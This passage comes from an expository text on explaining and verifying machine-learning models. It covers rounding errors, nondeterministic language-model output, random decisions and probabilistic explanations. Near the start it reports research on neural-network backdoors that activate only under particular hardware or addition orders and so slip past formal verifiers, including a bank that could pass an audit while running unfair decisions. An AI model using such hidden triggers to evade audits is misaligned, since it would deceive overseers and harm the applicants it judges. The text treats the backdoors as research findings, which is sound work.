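| MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN | missed | found | missed | missed |
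| DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ, RefineZono | missed | found | found | missed |

Szász and colleagues also ran the networks in eight environments. The classifier classified 98.11% of pictures correctly when no backdoor was active and 0.11% when one was. The easy backdoor became active in five environments and the medium backdoor in one. For example, with the PyTorch library on a graphics processor (GPU), the network with the easy backdoor misclassified almost every picture when it processed them one at a time, but worked normally when it processed ten together.

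The hard backdoor never became active, so its danger is still hypothetical. Szász and colleagues reply that it is hard to list every order of operations that a complex system might use, so a verifier should allow for all of them. This is a fair standard for a proof. An ordinary network is unlikely to contain such a sum by accident, but a bank could, in principle, give an auditor a network whose equations produce fair decisions about applicants and then run it on hardware where the decisions are unfair.

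Covering every order of addition is difficult. Adding the largest numbers first, for example, doesn't always give the lowest total, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard. The task is much easier if the program always uses the same known order, because interval arithmetic is then practically sound as long as it follows that order with the same precision and rounding rules. Szász and colleagues didn't propose a practically sound verifier.

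### Verifiers that allow for rounding

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, describes a verifier that allows for the network's rounding errors. It builds on a quick check that uses a *Lipschitz constant*, *L*, which limits how fast the winning class's lead over a rival can shrink as the input changes. In the equations, no change of size *ε* or less can alter the class if, for every rival,

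*lead > L × ε*

For example, if the lead is 3, *L* is 5 and *ε* is 0.3, the lead can shrink by at most 1.5, so the class stays the same. Murray requires a larger lead:

*lead > L × ε + rounding bound*

The rounding bound has to cover every input within *ε* of the instance, since rounding errors differ from one input to the next.

In Murray's experiments on three ordinary image classifiers, the original check, which lacks the extra term, gave false certificates, but only for changes of about two millionths or less. For changes of the usual size, a search found no false certificate for any test picture. The rounding errors in these networks are tiny, and most of the certified pictures pass the check by a comfortable margin.

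Murray then altered the digit classifier by adding a million to each unit in its last hidden layer and cancelling the effect at the output. This made almost no difference to the equations, but the program now rounded much larger numbers, so its rounding errors grew about a millionfold. The classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The original check still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test pictures, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. A similar change to a classifier of small photographs produced at least 370 false certificates, or 7.9% of the total.

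The new check rejects all the false certificates that Murray found. It also rejects some true ones, but only a few except on the photographs, and measuring the network's rounding errors in higher precision recovers most of those. Murray compared the check with ERAN, the only other public verifier he knows of that allows for floating-point rounding in networks of this size. With 32-bit numbers, ERAN lost most of its certificates on most of the networks because its allowance for rounding was so large.

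Murray's proofs assume that the activation function adds no rounding error of its own, which is true of the ReLU but not of the sigmoid. The proofs are also about robustness, so someone would have to adapt the method to prove that a reason is sufficient.

A more direct approach is to verify the program's code, including its rounding, with tools made for ordinary software. Manino and colleagues tested eight such tools on 912 pieces of neural-network code. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% and an incorrect one on 3%, and they couldn't reliably check more than one layer at a time. Every deterministic program on a finite machine has an exact logical description, but these tools can rarely use it.

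### Why a language model's answer can vary

A large language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Even if it always chooses the most probable token, which researchers call greedy decoding or a temperature of zero, it can give different answers to the same prompt. Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with this setting and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

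Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how much such differences matter. They ran four smaller models with greedy decoding in 12 set-ups. The set-ups combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three *batch sizes* (the number of requests the computer processes together). They ran each set-up in three number formats. The least precise, BF16, is common in language models and keeps only two or three significant digits.

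The effect was largest for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that writes long chains of reasoning. On a mathematics competition with 30 problems, its accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups in BF16, but was the same in all of them with 32-bit numbers. On a larger set of mathematics problems, the set-ups gave different answers to over 90% of the problems in BF16 and to 2.2% with 32-bit numbers. Accuracy varied much less for the two models that don't write long chains of reasoning, with standard deviations of at most 2 points.

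Yuan and colleagues attribute these differences to parallel threads on the GPU, whose timing affects the order of addition. Thinking Machines quotes a sentence from their paper as an example of a common mistake. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gives identical results, despite the parallel work. But the result for one row of numbers changes when the GPU processes that row alone instead of in a batch of 2,048.

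A server usually processes requests from many users in one batch. If the batch is small, the GPU may split each long sum among several cores to keep them all busy. In a large batch, each core can do whole sums. The order of addition therefore depends on how many other people are using the server. Yuan and colleagues' measurements are compatible with this account, because the researchers deliberately changed the batch size and the hardware.

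According to Thinking Machines, the server is deterministic if we count everyone's requests as its input. But a user sees only their own prompt. An explanation that mentions only that prompt applies to every batch that could include the prompt, so it can be true only if the output is the same in every such batch.

### What repeatable output costs

Thinking Machines rewrote the GPU routines so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch size, and all 1,000 answers about Feynman became identical. In a test with a smaller model, producing 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the original routines, 55 with the new ones, and 42 after the company improved one of them. Yuan and colleagues' remedy, 32-bit arithmetic, takes about twice as much time and memory as BF16. They also offer a version that stores the weights in 16 bits but calculates in 32, which uses 34% less memory than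 full 32-bit arithmetic. It makes differences rarer but can't rule them out.

Other researchers have since measured how much batch-independent routines slow down busier systems. *CoRun* (2026) reports that they can reduce the tokens a server produces per second by up to 74%. In an example from *LLM-42* (2026), a single request for repeatable output slows down every other request in its batch and reduces total output by 56%. *LLM-42* instead generates text with the fast routines, then checks it and redoes any part that differs from the repeatable result. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) keeps many of the fast routines and fixes only the settings that would otherwise change with the batch. It reports that each token takes 4% to 17% longer than usual, compared with at least 67% longer in existing deterministic modes.

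Like batch size, splitting a long prompt into pieces or reusing earlier calculations can change the order of operations. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for running language models. Most of the modes passed every test with the model Llama 3.1, but all four modes they tried with Gemma 3 had mismatches in every kind of test. Some of these modes guarantee only that the batch won't affect the results, so the mismatches aren't necessarily bugs.

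Qin and colleagues built their own system and gave a machine-checked proof that the same prompt and starting state always produce the same output, bit for bit. The proof relies on some unverified parts, including the compiler that translates the GPU routines. The system is slower than the usual modes of vLLM and SGLang but faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode.

### Naming the arithmetic or proving a margin

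An explanation of the running program may need to name the arithmetic the program depends on. For example, it is true that the bank's program approves an applicant with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 when it adds them from left to right in double precision. For a network, the order of operations can also depend on the hardware, the software version and the batch size, so the explanation has to specify these, unless the system guarantees that they make no difference. A proof about the equations may not apply to the program even if the program's output is repeatable. Qin and colleagues point out that a system can meet their definition while always returning a different result from the one the model's equations give.

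An applicant can't do much with details like these. The alternative is to prove that, for every input the explanation covers, the exact score is further from the threshold than rounding could move it. A standard result in numerical analysis limits the rounding error of a sum, whatever the order of addition. For three positive scores that add to about 0.6 in double precision, the error is less than 10⁻¹⁵. An applicant with an exact total of 0.61 is 0.01 above the threshold, so the program approves her whatever order it adds the scores in. The number format is then the only such detail her explanation needs.

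A verifier that used the same limit would have exposed the hardest backdoor built by Szász and colleagues. With 2⁵³ in the sum, the limit allows for an error of about 1,000, so the verifier couldn't have ruled out a result of 0.

The margin has to come from a proved limit on the rounding error. Jia and Rinard warn against guessing the margin, for example by proving robustness to changes of 0.1 and then claiming it only for 0.09999, because a network can amplify rounding errors. They suggest avoiding the problem by restricting the network's numbers to multiples of fixed steps. If the steps are large enough compared with the possible error, the program can round each result to the nearest permitted value and recover the exact answer.

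As with δ-decidability, the method fails for an input exactly on the threshold, like the applicant with 0.6 points. An explanation that reaches almost to the threshold may leave too little margin. This is a risk for methods that widen an explanation's ranges as far as they can, such as Rocha Filho and colleagues' method. Stopping slightly earlier would leave more margin but reduce coverage.

A margin can also be impossible to establish because the network's rounding errors are too large, as in the classifiers that Murray altered, or because nobody has a useful limit on them. Manino and colleagues note that standard functions used in many activation functions, such as the exponential, can give different results in different software libraries.

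In language models, the margin is often too small to absorb rounding errors. In the reasoning models that Yuan and colleagues tested, the two most probable tokens were often almost tied. In one of their examples, "know" led "have" by almost six percentage points in one run, and "have" led by 0.01 points in another. The two runs had produced identical text up to that point, so rounding alone had moved the gap by about six points. An explanation of a whole answer would need a sufficient margin at every token.

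## What can be true of a system whose output is partly random?

Rounding can make a program's output vary by accident, but many systems vary on purpose. A language model usually draws each token at random, favouring likelier ones. A bank might also add randomness to its lending, for example to find out whether the people it usually refuses would repay. Suppose it changes the loan model so that applicants who meet the rule, by having at least two of the three favourable facts, are approved with probability 0.9, and all others with probability 0.1. The program makes a fresh random draw for each application.

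Our applicant has a high income, no debt and a short time in her job, so she meets the conditions of the rule "high income and no debt guarantee approval". That rule was true of the old model but is false of the new one, which refuses about one in ten such applicants even when it works as the bank intended. Adding her short employment to the explanation doesn't make it true, because the same person can apply twice and be approved once and refused once.

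Other statements about the new model can still be true. Which ones matter depends on what someone wants to explain:

- *The distribution* is the set of probabilities the program gives to its possible outputs. An explanation of it might be "the program approves people with a high income and no debt with probability 0.9".
- *The single outcome* is what happened on one occasion, such as the refusal of an applicant who met the rule.
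- *The seeded run* is the same occasion with the random draw included among the facts. An explanation of it might be "the program refused her because she drew 0.95".

### Explaining the distribution

Although the program's decision varies, its probability of approving a given applicant doesn't. This probability, *p(x)*, is an ordinary function with one value for each input, so the definition of a sufficient reason still works with *p* in place of the output. High income and no debt are sufficient for a probability of 0.9. Someone who has the code can prove this as before, by searching for an applicant with both facts and a different probability and finding none. A claim about the distribution is therefore exactly true or false. The 0.9 applies to each applicant separately, so it isn't a precision.

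A claim about how likely a system's outputs are has to name any settings that change the probabilities. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, describes a language model as a family of probability distributions, one for each prompt. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, changes these distributions, so Beckers treats the model at each temperature as effectively a different model.

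Someone without the code has to estimate the probability by running the program repeatedly. An inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits the error. If *n* independent runs have a true approval probability *p* and an observed approval rate *p̂*, then

*Pr( |p̂ − p| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)*

To be within 0.05 of the truth with 95% confidence, we set *ε* to 0.05 and require the right-hand side to be at most 0.05. This gives

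*n ≥ ln(2 / 0.05) / (2 × 0.05²) ≈ 737.8*

so 738 runs are enough, whatever the true probability is. Greater accuracy is expensive, because halving the permitted error requires four times as many runs. Getting within 0.01 takes 18,445.

These runs are all for one applicant. To have 95% confidence in the estimates for all eight kinds of applicant at once, an auditor would need 1,154 runs for each, or 9,232 in total. With 30 yes-or-no features, the auditor would need over five trillion runs by the same method, mainly because there are more than a billion kinds of applicant. An auditor can therefore use sampling to check a probability for a particular person, but not a claim about everyone an explanation covers, unless it covers few kinds of applicant. The number of possible outputs matters too. Beckers notes that repeated runs can reveal a language model's distribution for yes-or-no and multiple-choice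 questions, but not when the model could give a vast number of answers.

Randomness also changes what counts as a counterexample. One refusal disproves "the program always approves people like her", but not "the program approves people like her with probability 0.9". If the second claim is true, an auditor who runs her application 29 times has about a 95% chance of seeing a refusal. Even ten refusals in a row wouldn't disprove it, although the chance of that is one in ten billion. Runs of the program can make a false claim about probabilities very hard to believe, but only the code can show for certain that it is false.

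### Explaining a single outcome

Suppose the program refuses our applicant, and she asks why. Philosophers of science disagree about whether an unlikely event like this has an explanation.

Carl Hempel, who had left statistical laws out of his 1948 essay with Oppenheim, dealt with them in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965). He held that a statistical explanation must make the event highly probable. If most patients with a streptococcal infection recover after taking penicillin, this law and the fact that a patient took penicillin explain his recovery, because they show it was to be expected. By this standard, meeting the rule could explain an approval, since an applicant who meets it has a 0.9 probability of being approved, but nothing in our applicant's application could explain her refusal.

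Richard Jeffrey objected in 1969 that we understand the unlikely results of a chance process as well as the likely ones. If a coin lands heads nine times out of ten, that fact about the coin accounts for tails as well as heads. The probability describes how the process works, and it is no less informative when it is low. On this view, the bank can explain a refusal as well as an approval.

Wesley Salmon argued that high probability isn't enough either. Most people who take vitamin C for a cold recover within a week, but so do most people who don't, so the vitamin doesn't explain the recovery. Salmon required an explanatory fact to make a difference to the probability. This test rules out employment as an explanation for our applicant, since the program would approve her with probability 0.9 whether she had been in her job for a long or short time. Meeting the rule passes the test because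 it changed the probability of refusal, even though it made refusal less likely. Salmon accepted that such facts belong in an explanation, which many people find odd. "You were refused, and your high income counted against that" is accurate, but it doesn't sound like a reason for the refusal.

Peter Railton offered an account in 1978 that keeps more of Hempel and Oppenheim's original scheme. In his example, a uranium nucleus decays during a short period, although the probability that it would do so was tiny. Physicists can't deduce the decay, but they can deduce its probability from a law about such nuclei and a description of the mechanism. The explanation consists of that deduction and a further statement that the decay did occur. A letter to our applicant on this pattern would be:

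"You met the rule. The program uses a random draw that refuses one in ten applicants who meet it, and it refused you."

Every statement in this letter is true. The letter also helps her predict what will happen if she applies again, which "refused because of short employment" would not. But it doesn't explain why the program refused her instead of approving her, because an approval letter could give the same law and the same facts. Railton would reply that for a process that is random by nature, there is nothing more to know. This defence works for uranium, but most computers produce their "random" numbers by a fixed calculation, so there is usually more to know about why the program refused our applicant.

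### Likely explanations and powerful ones

In Railton's examples, the explainer knows the facts and only the outcome is a matter of chance. Chajewska and Halpern (1997), in *Defining Explanation in Probabilistic Systems*, consider systems that are also uncertain about the facts, such as a medical diagnosis program that is given a symptom and has to infer the disease. They compare two ways of choosing the best explanation.

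According to the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, a fact explains an event if learning it would have made the event less surprising. The computer scientist Judea Pearl instead looks for the most probable complete description of the situation, given the event. Chajewska and Halpern show how these accounts can conflict. A bag contains 99 coins that land heads nine times out of ten and one coin that lands tails nine times out of ten. Someone picks a coin at random, tosses it and gets tails.

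"It was the tails coin" explains the result well in Gärdenfors's sense, because it raises the probability of tails from about 0.11 to 0.9. But there is only one such coin, and even after tails came up, the chance that she picked it is about 8%. Pearl's method gives "it was a heads coin", which is probably true but lowers the probability of tails.

The loan model gives the same numbers if 99% of applicants meet the rule. Out of 10,000 applicants, 9,900 meet it, and the program refuses about 990 of them. It also refuses about 90 of the 100 who fail it. A clerk who knew only that the program had refused an applicant might say it did so because she failed the rule. That explanation would account well for the refusal, but it would be false in 11 cases out of 12. An explanation's ability to account for an outcome is therefore poor evidence that it is true.

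Both methods have further problems. Under Gärdenfors's definition, "the program refused her and a coin landed heads" counts as an explanation of the refusal, since it makes the refusal certain. The result of Pearl's method depends on how finely one describes the situation. In his own example, a patient has an 80% chance of being healthy and a 20% chance of having a fatal disease. If the description also includes which of eight equally likely holidays a healthy patient will take, each healthy possibility has a probability of only 10%, so the fatal disease becomes the "best" explanation.

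Chajewska and Halpern respond by requiring an explanation to give a cause, which excludes the event itself and anything that merely accompanies it. They then rate each candidate explanation by how much it raises the probability of the event and by how probable the explanation was beforehand. One explanation is better than another only if it does at least as well on both. Neither explanation of the coin toss is better than the other by this test, so the user has to choose. This is a reasonable way to rank guesses, but a bank that keeps its applicants' details does not need to guess whether someone met the rule.

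They also distinguish explaining a fact from explaining a belief. Wet grass can explain why someone believes it rained, but not why it rained. Truths about a model and truths about the world differ in much the same way.

### Including the random draw

For a program, the missing part of the explanation is the random draw. We can write the output as

*output = f(x, u)*

where *x* is the application and *u* is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. *f* is deterministic, so the same application and the same draw always give the same decision. *Heads or Tails* (2025) describes a language model in this way, with one random number for each token. The numbers come from a generator that starts from a seed, so a bank that records the seed can repeat the run, as long as rounding doesn't also vary.

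Once the random draw *u* counts as an input, explanations can again be true without exception. If the program approves every applicant with a high income and no debt whenever *u* is below 0.9, then "The program approves anyone who has a high income, no debt and a draw below 0.9" has no counterexample.

The program has to approve 10% of the applicants who fail the rule, but the probabilities don't determine which draws lead to approval. One design approves these applicants when *u* is below 0.1, and another when *u* is at least 0.9.

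| Draw | Meets the rule (both designs) | Fails the rule, low-draw design | Fails the rule, high-draw design |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.1 | approve | approve | refuse |
| 0.1 to below 0.9 | approve | refuse | refuse |
| 0.9 or above | refuse | refuse | approve |

Suppose our applicant draws 0.95, so the program refuses her in either design. In the low-draw design, the program refuses everyone with that draw, so the draw alone is a sufficient reason for her refusal, and failing the rule would have changed nothing. In the high-draw design, the program would have approved her if she had failed the rule. The minimal sufficient reason for her refusal is then the draw together with her high income and lack of debt, so it's true that the program refused her partly because her finances were good.

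The designs also differ in whether "If you had met the rule, the program would have approved you" is true of an applicant who fails the rule and is refused. In the high-draw design it is always true, because her draw must have been below 0.9. In the low-draw design her draw was 0.1 or above, and the statement is false for the one in nine such applicants who drew at least 0.9. An outsider who ran both programs a million times would see the same approval rates and couldn't tell which counterfactuals were true.

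### Choosing among the designs

Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, met this problem when they tried to work out what would have happened to a particular patient under a different treatment. A model of the illness might give the probability of each result under each treatment, but they show that many mechanisms fit these probabilities and give different answers for the patient. No data can show which mechanism is correct, so they had to make an assumption.

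The assumption they chose is *counterfactual stability*. Under this assumption, a different treatment could have changed the observed result to another only if it multiplied the other result's probability by a larger factor than the observed result's. In the loan model, failing the rule raises the probability of refusal from 0.1 to 0.9 and lowers the probability of approval from 0.9 to 0.1. Someone whom the program refused despite meeting the rule would therefore also have been refused if she had failed it. The low-draw design satisfies this condition, but the high-draw design violates it.

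With two possible outputs, stability determines the counterfactuals. With more outputs it may not, so Oberst and Sontag use a specific mechanism that satisfies stability, the *Gumbel-max* method. For each possible output, the program draws a random number from the Gumbel distribution, which is bell-like with a long right tail. It adds this number to the logarithm of the output's probability and returns the output with the highest total. This produces each output with the right probability. To work out what would have happened in other circumstances, one keeps the same random numbers and changes the probabilities.

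They tested the method on 1,000 simulated patients with sepsis, using a model of the illness that left out blood sugar and diabetes. Standard estimates suggested that a new treatment policy was better than the one the patients had received, when it was worse. The counterfactuals were just as optimistic on average, but they identified which patients would supposedly have lived. In one such case, the policy stopped treatment while the patient's blood sugar was dangerously low. The counterfactuals were false of the simulated patients, and inspecting such cases revealed the flaw in the model.

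Stability is an untestable assumption about a patient, but a program may not require it, because the bank can read the code to see which design the program uses. If the program uses the high-draw design, a counterfactual that assumes stability is false of the program, however natural it seems.

### Replaying a language model

Language models make the same problem harder, because each word they choose affects the probabilities of all later words. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues solve it in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) by building the Gumbel-max method into the model's sampler and recording the state of the random number generator at every token. Reusing the seed alone isn't enough, because if someone changes a word in the middle of an answer and restarts the model from there, the sequence of draws also restarts, and the later words don't get their original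 draws.

In one test, the model Llama 3 8B wrote a story about Captain Lyra, who finds a legendary island, loses its treasure and ends up alone. The researchers changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and had the model rewrite the rest. The story diverged after a few words when the model used new random numbers. When it reused the numbers recorded from the original run, the next sentence stayed the same, but Maeve then used a wish to bring back her lost love and lived happily. Since only the name had changed in that second version, it is true of this run that the captain's name made a difference to the ending.

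This kind of comparison can show effects that don't appear in a summary of the outputs. Chatzi and colleagues had the model invent census records for 114 people. The men and women had the same median income. The researchers then changed each person's sex and had the model regenerate the rest of the record with the same random numbers. For most people who were originally men, income stayed the same or fell, and for most who were originally women, it stayed the same or rose.

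In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) work with text for which nobody recorded the random numbers used to generate it. They assume that the model used the Gumbel-max method and draw a set of random numbers that would have produced the text. Many sets would have produced it, so the counterfactual is itself random, as *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out.

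They used the method to test claims about edits to a model. One edit was supposed to move the Louvre from Paris to Rome in the model GPT2-XL and change nothing else. When they replayed text from unrelated Wikipedia prompts through the edited model, it differed from the original by about 10% to 15%, so the edit had side effects. The edit also often failed to move the Louvre, since 45.4% of the replayed sentences about the museum still put it in Paris.

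Chatzi and colleagues' counterfactuals are true of their system by construction, because it uses the Gumbel-max method and they kept its random numbers. Ravfogel and colleagues' counterfactuals are true of the original system only if it sampled the way they assume. They acknowledge that the mechanism can't be identified from the probabilities alone, and defend their choice as simple and long used in models of human decisions.

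Other papers avoid the choice. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, could not control or record the sampling noise, so it uses deterministic decoding. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses the recovered noise to control how closely new text resembles a reference text, which doesn't require that the noise actually produced the reference.

### Should the draw stay the same?

Beckers thinks this approach answers a question most people haven't asked. The designers of a language model intend its choices to be random, and the details of the random number generator are incidental. One common sampler puts all tokens in a fixed order, adds up their probabilities and stops at the first token where the sum exceeds the random number. Changing the order would leave every probability the same but could change which token the model "would have" chosen.

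Beckers therefore proposes a simpler rule, under which people find out what a model would have answered to a different prompt by giving it that prompt. The original answer doesn't affect the result, so the counterfactual probabilities are just the model's ordinary probabilities for the new prompt. This works for any model that people can query, including commercial ones whose samplers are undisclosed.

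If our refused applicant, whose draw was 0.95, had failed the rule, her probability of approval would have been 0 in the low-draw design, 1 in the high-draw design and 0.1 on Beckers's account. These answers don't contradict one another, because the first two are based on her original draw and the third is based on a new one. Anyone giving an explanation has to specify which answer they mean.

Beckers also objects that Gumbel-based counterfactuals favour outputs close to the original. This suits someone who wants to change one word of a story and keep the rest, but people seeking a counterfactual explanation usually want a small change to the input that produces a very different output. The bias makes such changes harder to find. Chatzi and colleagues agree that whether this stability is appropriate depends on the application.

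The choice seems to depend on what the applicant wants to do. If she suspects that a clerk interfered with her case, she needs the recorded draw, since only that can show whether the program produced the refusal. If she is deciding whether to apply again, she needs the probability, and the old draw is irrelevant.

### Knowing an explanation without seeing the draw

Some systems vary without having known probabilities. A recruiter might change her mind, and nobody can say how often she will. Finkbeiner and Siber (2025), in *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties*, study what people can know about such systems. In their account, a person knows a statement if it is true on every run of the system that the person can't tell apart from the actual one. Computer scientists call a requirement like this, which concerns many runs at once, a *hyperproperty*.

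Their example is a hiring system that works in rounds. In each round, a recruiter secretly decides which job to fill (accounting, sales or IT) and whether to hire a man or a woman. At the same time, an applicant chooses a job to apply for and states a gender. The applicant gets an offer if both match. The system has two versions, which differ only in what the applicant learns afterwards. In one, the applicant learns the recruiter's choices, and in the other, only whether they got an offer.

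Suppose a woman applies for the IT job when the recruiter wants a woman for sales. The statement "If I had applied for sales, I would have got an offer" is true in both versions. In the version that reveals the recruiter's choices, she knows it is true. In the other version, she can know only that some other application would have succeeded, because the run would have looked the same to her if the recruiter had wanted a woman for accounting, and the statement would then have been false.

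Finkbeiner and Siber call a system explainable in the stronger sense if every applicant who gets no offer knows of a particular change to her application that would have led to one. Revealing the recruiter's choices satisfies this requirement without letting applicants exploit those choices, because applicants learn them only after applying. If an applicant can't qualify for accounting and the recruiter wants an accountant, no change on her side would have helped, but she may still know that a different choice by the recruiter would have. Under a weaker version of the requirement, this is also an explanation.

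This definition of knowledge is close to truthfulness. If someone knows an explanation, it has no counterexample among the runs she can't rule out, so those runs serve as its coverage. In the loan model, an applicant who fails the rule and is refused without seeing her draw can't rule out any draw that leads to a refusal. Even if she has read the code, she knows "I would have been approved if I had met the rule" only in the high-draw design. In the low-draw design, she would also have to learn that her draw was below 0.9.

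Finkbeiner and Siber prove that a program can check such requirements for any system with finitely many states. The computation required can be enormous, since it grows as a tower of exponentials with the number of nested claims about knowledge or counterfactuals, but useful requirements contain only a few. Their definition also ignores how likely each run is, so a single possible exception prevents knowledge, even if it would occur once in a billion applications. They suggest adding probabilities in future work.

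## Can an explanation that is only nearly right count as true?

The original loan model, which approves anyone who has at least two of three favourable facts, makes no random choices. But a bank doesn't know who will apply next, so it can still ask how likely an explanation is to be right about the next applicant it covers. "Approved because of high income" isn't truthful, but if the model approved almost everyone with a high income, the bank might accept the explanation as good enough.

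Researchers have made this idea exact. Let *f* be the model, *v* the instance, *S* a set of features and *t* a threshold such as 0.95. *S* is a *probabilistic sufficient reason* for the output *f(v)* if, for an input *x* drawn at random from a chosen distribution,

*Pr( f(x) = f(v), given that xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i in S ) ≥ t*

The probability on the left is the explanation's precision, which Dasgupta and colleagues call sufficiency. An ordinary sufficient reason has a precision of 1, so it meets any threshold.

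The main argument for accepting explanations that are right with probability less than 1 is that guaranteed explanations are often too long to read. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) cite psychological research suggesting that people can handle only four or five interacting facts at once. In their example, it takes six conditions to guarantee that a bank will approve an applicant, including her citizenship and the age of her account. An explanation that uses only two of the six, a high enough income and a low enough debt-to-income ratio, might be right for 98% of the applicants who meet both.

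### Precision depends on who applies

"High income" has a precision of 3/4 if all eight kinds of applicant are equally likely. Now suppose that only one applicant in ten is free of debt and only one in ten has been in a job for a long time, and that the three facts are independent. Someone with a high income needs at least one of the other two facts for approval, and the probability of having one is

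*1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19*

The model and the explanation haven't changed, but the precision has fallen from 75% to 19%. "High income and no debt" still has a precision of 100%, because it has no exceptions, whatever the distribution.

Many papers treat all combinations of feature values as equally likely. Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021), in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, instead try to use the distribution of real inputs. They train a second model, a probabilistic circuit, to estimate how often each combination occurs in the data. Even with this circuit, calculating an explanation's exact precision is usually too hard, so they use the average score that the classifier gives to the inputs the explanation covers. A program can calculate this average quickly for forests of decision trees.

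The average score also sets a lower limit on precision. Suppose a model approves applicants who score at least 0.5, and those whom an explanation covers score 0.86 on average and never more than 0.95. Since refused applicants score below 0.5, the average could only reach 0.86 if the model approved more than 80% of them. In general, for an approval,

*precision > (average score − threshold) / (highest possible score − threshold)*

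Wang and colleagues compared their method with Anchors on a classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 5s. The target precision for Anchors was 0.95, but its explanations averaged 0.66 on images drawn from the circuit. Their method's explanations averaged 0.86 with the same number of pixels and 0.99 with ten pixels. The test favours their method, which chose pixels using the same distribution as the test, whereas Anchors samples inputs differently.

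They also used the adult census data, reduced to 11 features. Guaranteed explanations needed 4.3 features on average, or 39% of the total, while two features were enough for an average precision of 0.95. Anchors did as well, with a precision of 0.98 from about two features. When Ignatiev counted over all possible inputs, the precision of Anchors on the adult data was only 0.67. The two experiments used different classifiers, so they don't isolate the effect of the distribution. But we would expect such a gap if most of the exceptions were combinations of feature values that rarely occur in real people.

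### When a true detail makes an explanation worse

Adding a condition to a guaranteed explanation can make it needlessly long, but can't make it false. If an explanation isn't guaranteed, though, an extra condition can lower its precision. The table gives the precision of every possible explanation of our applicant's approval, assuming all eight inputs are equally likely.

| Facts in the explanation | Precision |
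|---|---|
| high income, no debt, short employment | 1 |
| high income, no debt | 1 |
| high income, short employment | 1/2 |
| no debt, short employment | 1/2 |
| high income | 3/4 |
| no debt | 3/4 |
| short employment | 1/4 |
| none | 1/2 |

"High income and short employment" describes the applicant more fully than "high income", but its precision is only 1/2 because it covers applicants with and without debts, and the model rejects those with debts. Her short employment counts against approval, so including it restricts the explanation to applicants the model is more likely to reject.

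This causes trouble for the deletion algorithm, which frees one feature at a time and keeps it if the explanation stops working without it. Suppose the bank requires a precision of 0.75. If the algorithm frees income first, the precision drops to 0.5, so it keeps income. It keeps debt for the same reason. It then frees employment, the precision rises to 1, and it ends with "high income and no debt". But either of these facts alone has a precision of 0.75, which meets the requirement. The algorithm kept income because of a test it ran while short employment was fixed, and that result no longer holds once employment is free.

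A second pass would find the shorter explanation here, but repeated passes can also fail. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three yes-or-no features, in which the model outputs "no" only when exactly two of them are present. The instance has all three, and the required precision is 5/8. Letting any one feature vary lowers the precision to 1/2, so the algorithm stops immediately and returns all three features. But the model outputs "yes" for five of the eight inputs, so an explanation with no features meets the threshold. A program might have to try every subset of the features to be sure of finding such explanations, and the number of subsets doubles with each added feature.

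Arenas and colleagues prove that no fast algorithm always finds a minimal probabilistic sufficient reason for a decision tree, unless every NP-complete problem has a fast algorithm. This is surprising because decision trees are among the easiest models to read, and the deletion algorithm quickly finds minimal reasons for them when those reasons must guarantee the output. With a lower threshold, a program can still easily calculate the precision of any one set of features, but it is hard to know which sets to try.

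The problem is easy again for *monotone* trees, in which improving a fact never turns an approval into a refusal. The loan model has this property. When all inputs are equally likely, holding an unfavourable fact about an approved applicant fixed never raises the precision. A program can therefore drop her unfavourable facts first and apply the deletion algorithm to the rest. For other trees, Arenas and colleagues show that solvers can find answers in practical cases, though without a guarantee of speed.

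Another option is to accept explanations that may not be minimal. In *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2023) look for explanations where removing any single feature would put them below the threshold, even if removing several together would not. They cite earlier experiments on decision trees in which 99.8% of such explanations were minimal. On binarized neural networks, their explanations were between one third and two thirds shorter than guaranteed ones.

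### Adding weights

Koriche and colleagues give each fact a weight to show a customer how much it counted and in which direction, which a list of facts alone doesn't show. In their example, a customer's interest rate of 8% is the sum of −3 points for a low debt ratio and +11 points for a short credit history. The contributions must add up to the model's actual output for the instance, and only a few weights may differ from zero.

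Such an explanation covers every input with the same weighted total as the instance. Its error is the average squared difference between the model's output for each of those inputs and its output for the instance. For a classifier with two classes, scaled as in the paper, the error is the share of those inputs that the model classifies differently from the instance.

Koriche and colleagues prove that finding the weights with the lowest error is extremely hard for neural networks. They instead minimise an error that is easier to work with, which measures how far the weighted total is from the model's output in a neighbourhood of the instance. They create this neighbourhood by switching each yes-or-no feature independently with a fixed probability. If that probability is 27% and the explanation has five weights, the inputs it covers make up at least 21% of the neighbourhood, so their average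 error can be at most 4.8 times the average for the whole neighbourhood.

They tested this on small neural networks trained on 16 public datasets, eight for classification and eight for predicting a number. With five weights, their explanations had a lower error than LIME's on 15 datasets and the same error on the other. In all 160 tests, LIME's linear model gave a different output from the network for the instance it was explaining. On the eight classification datasets, the average share of exceptions for their method ranged from under 1% for credit approvals to about 23% for the Nomao dataset.

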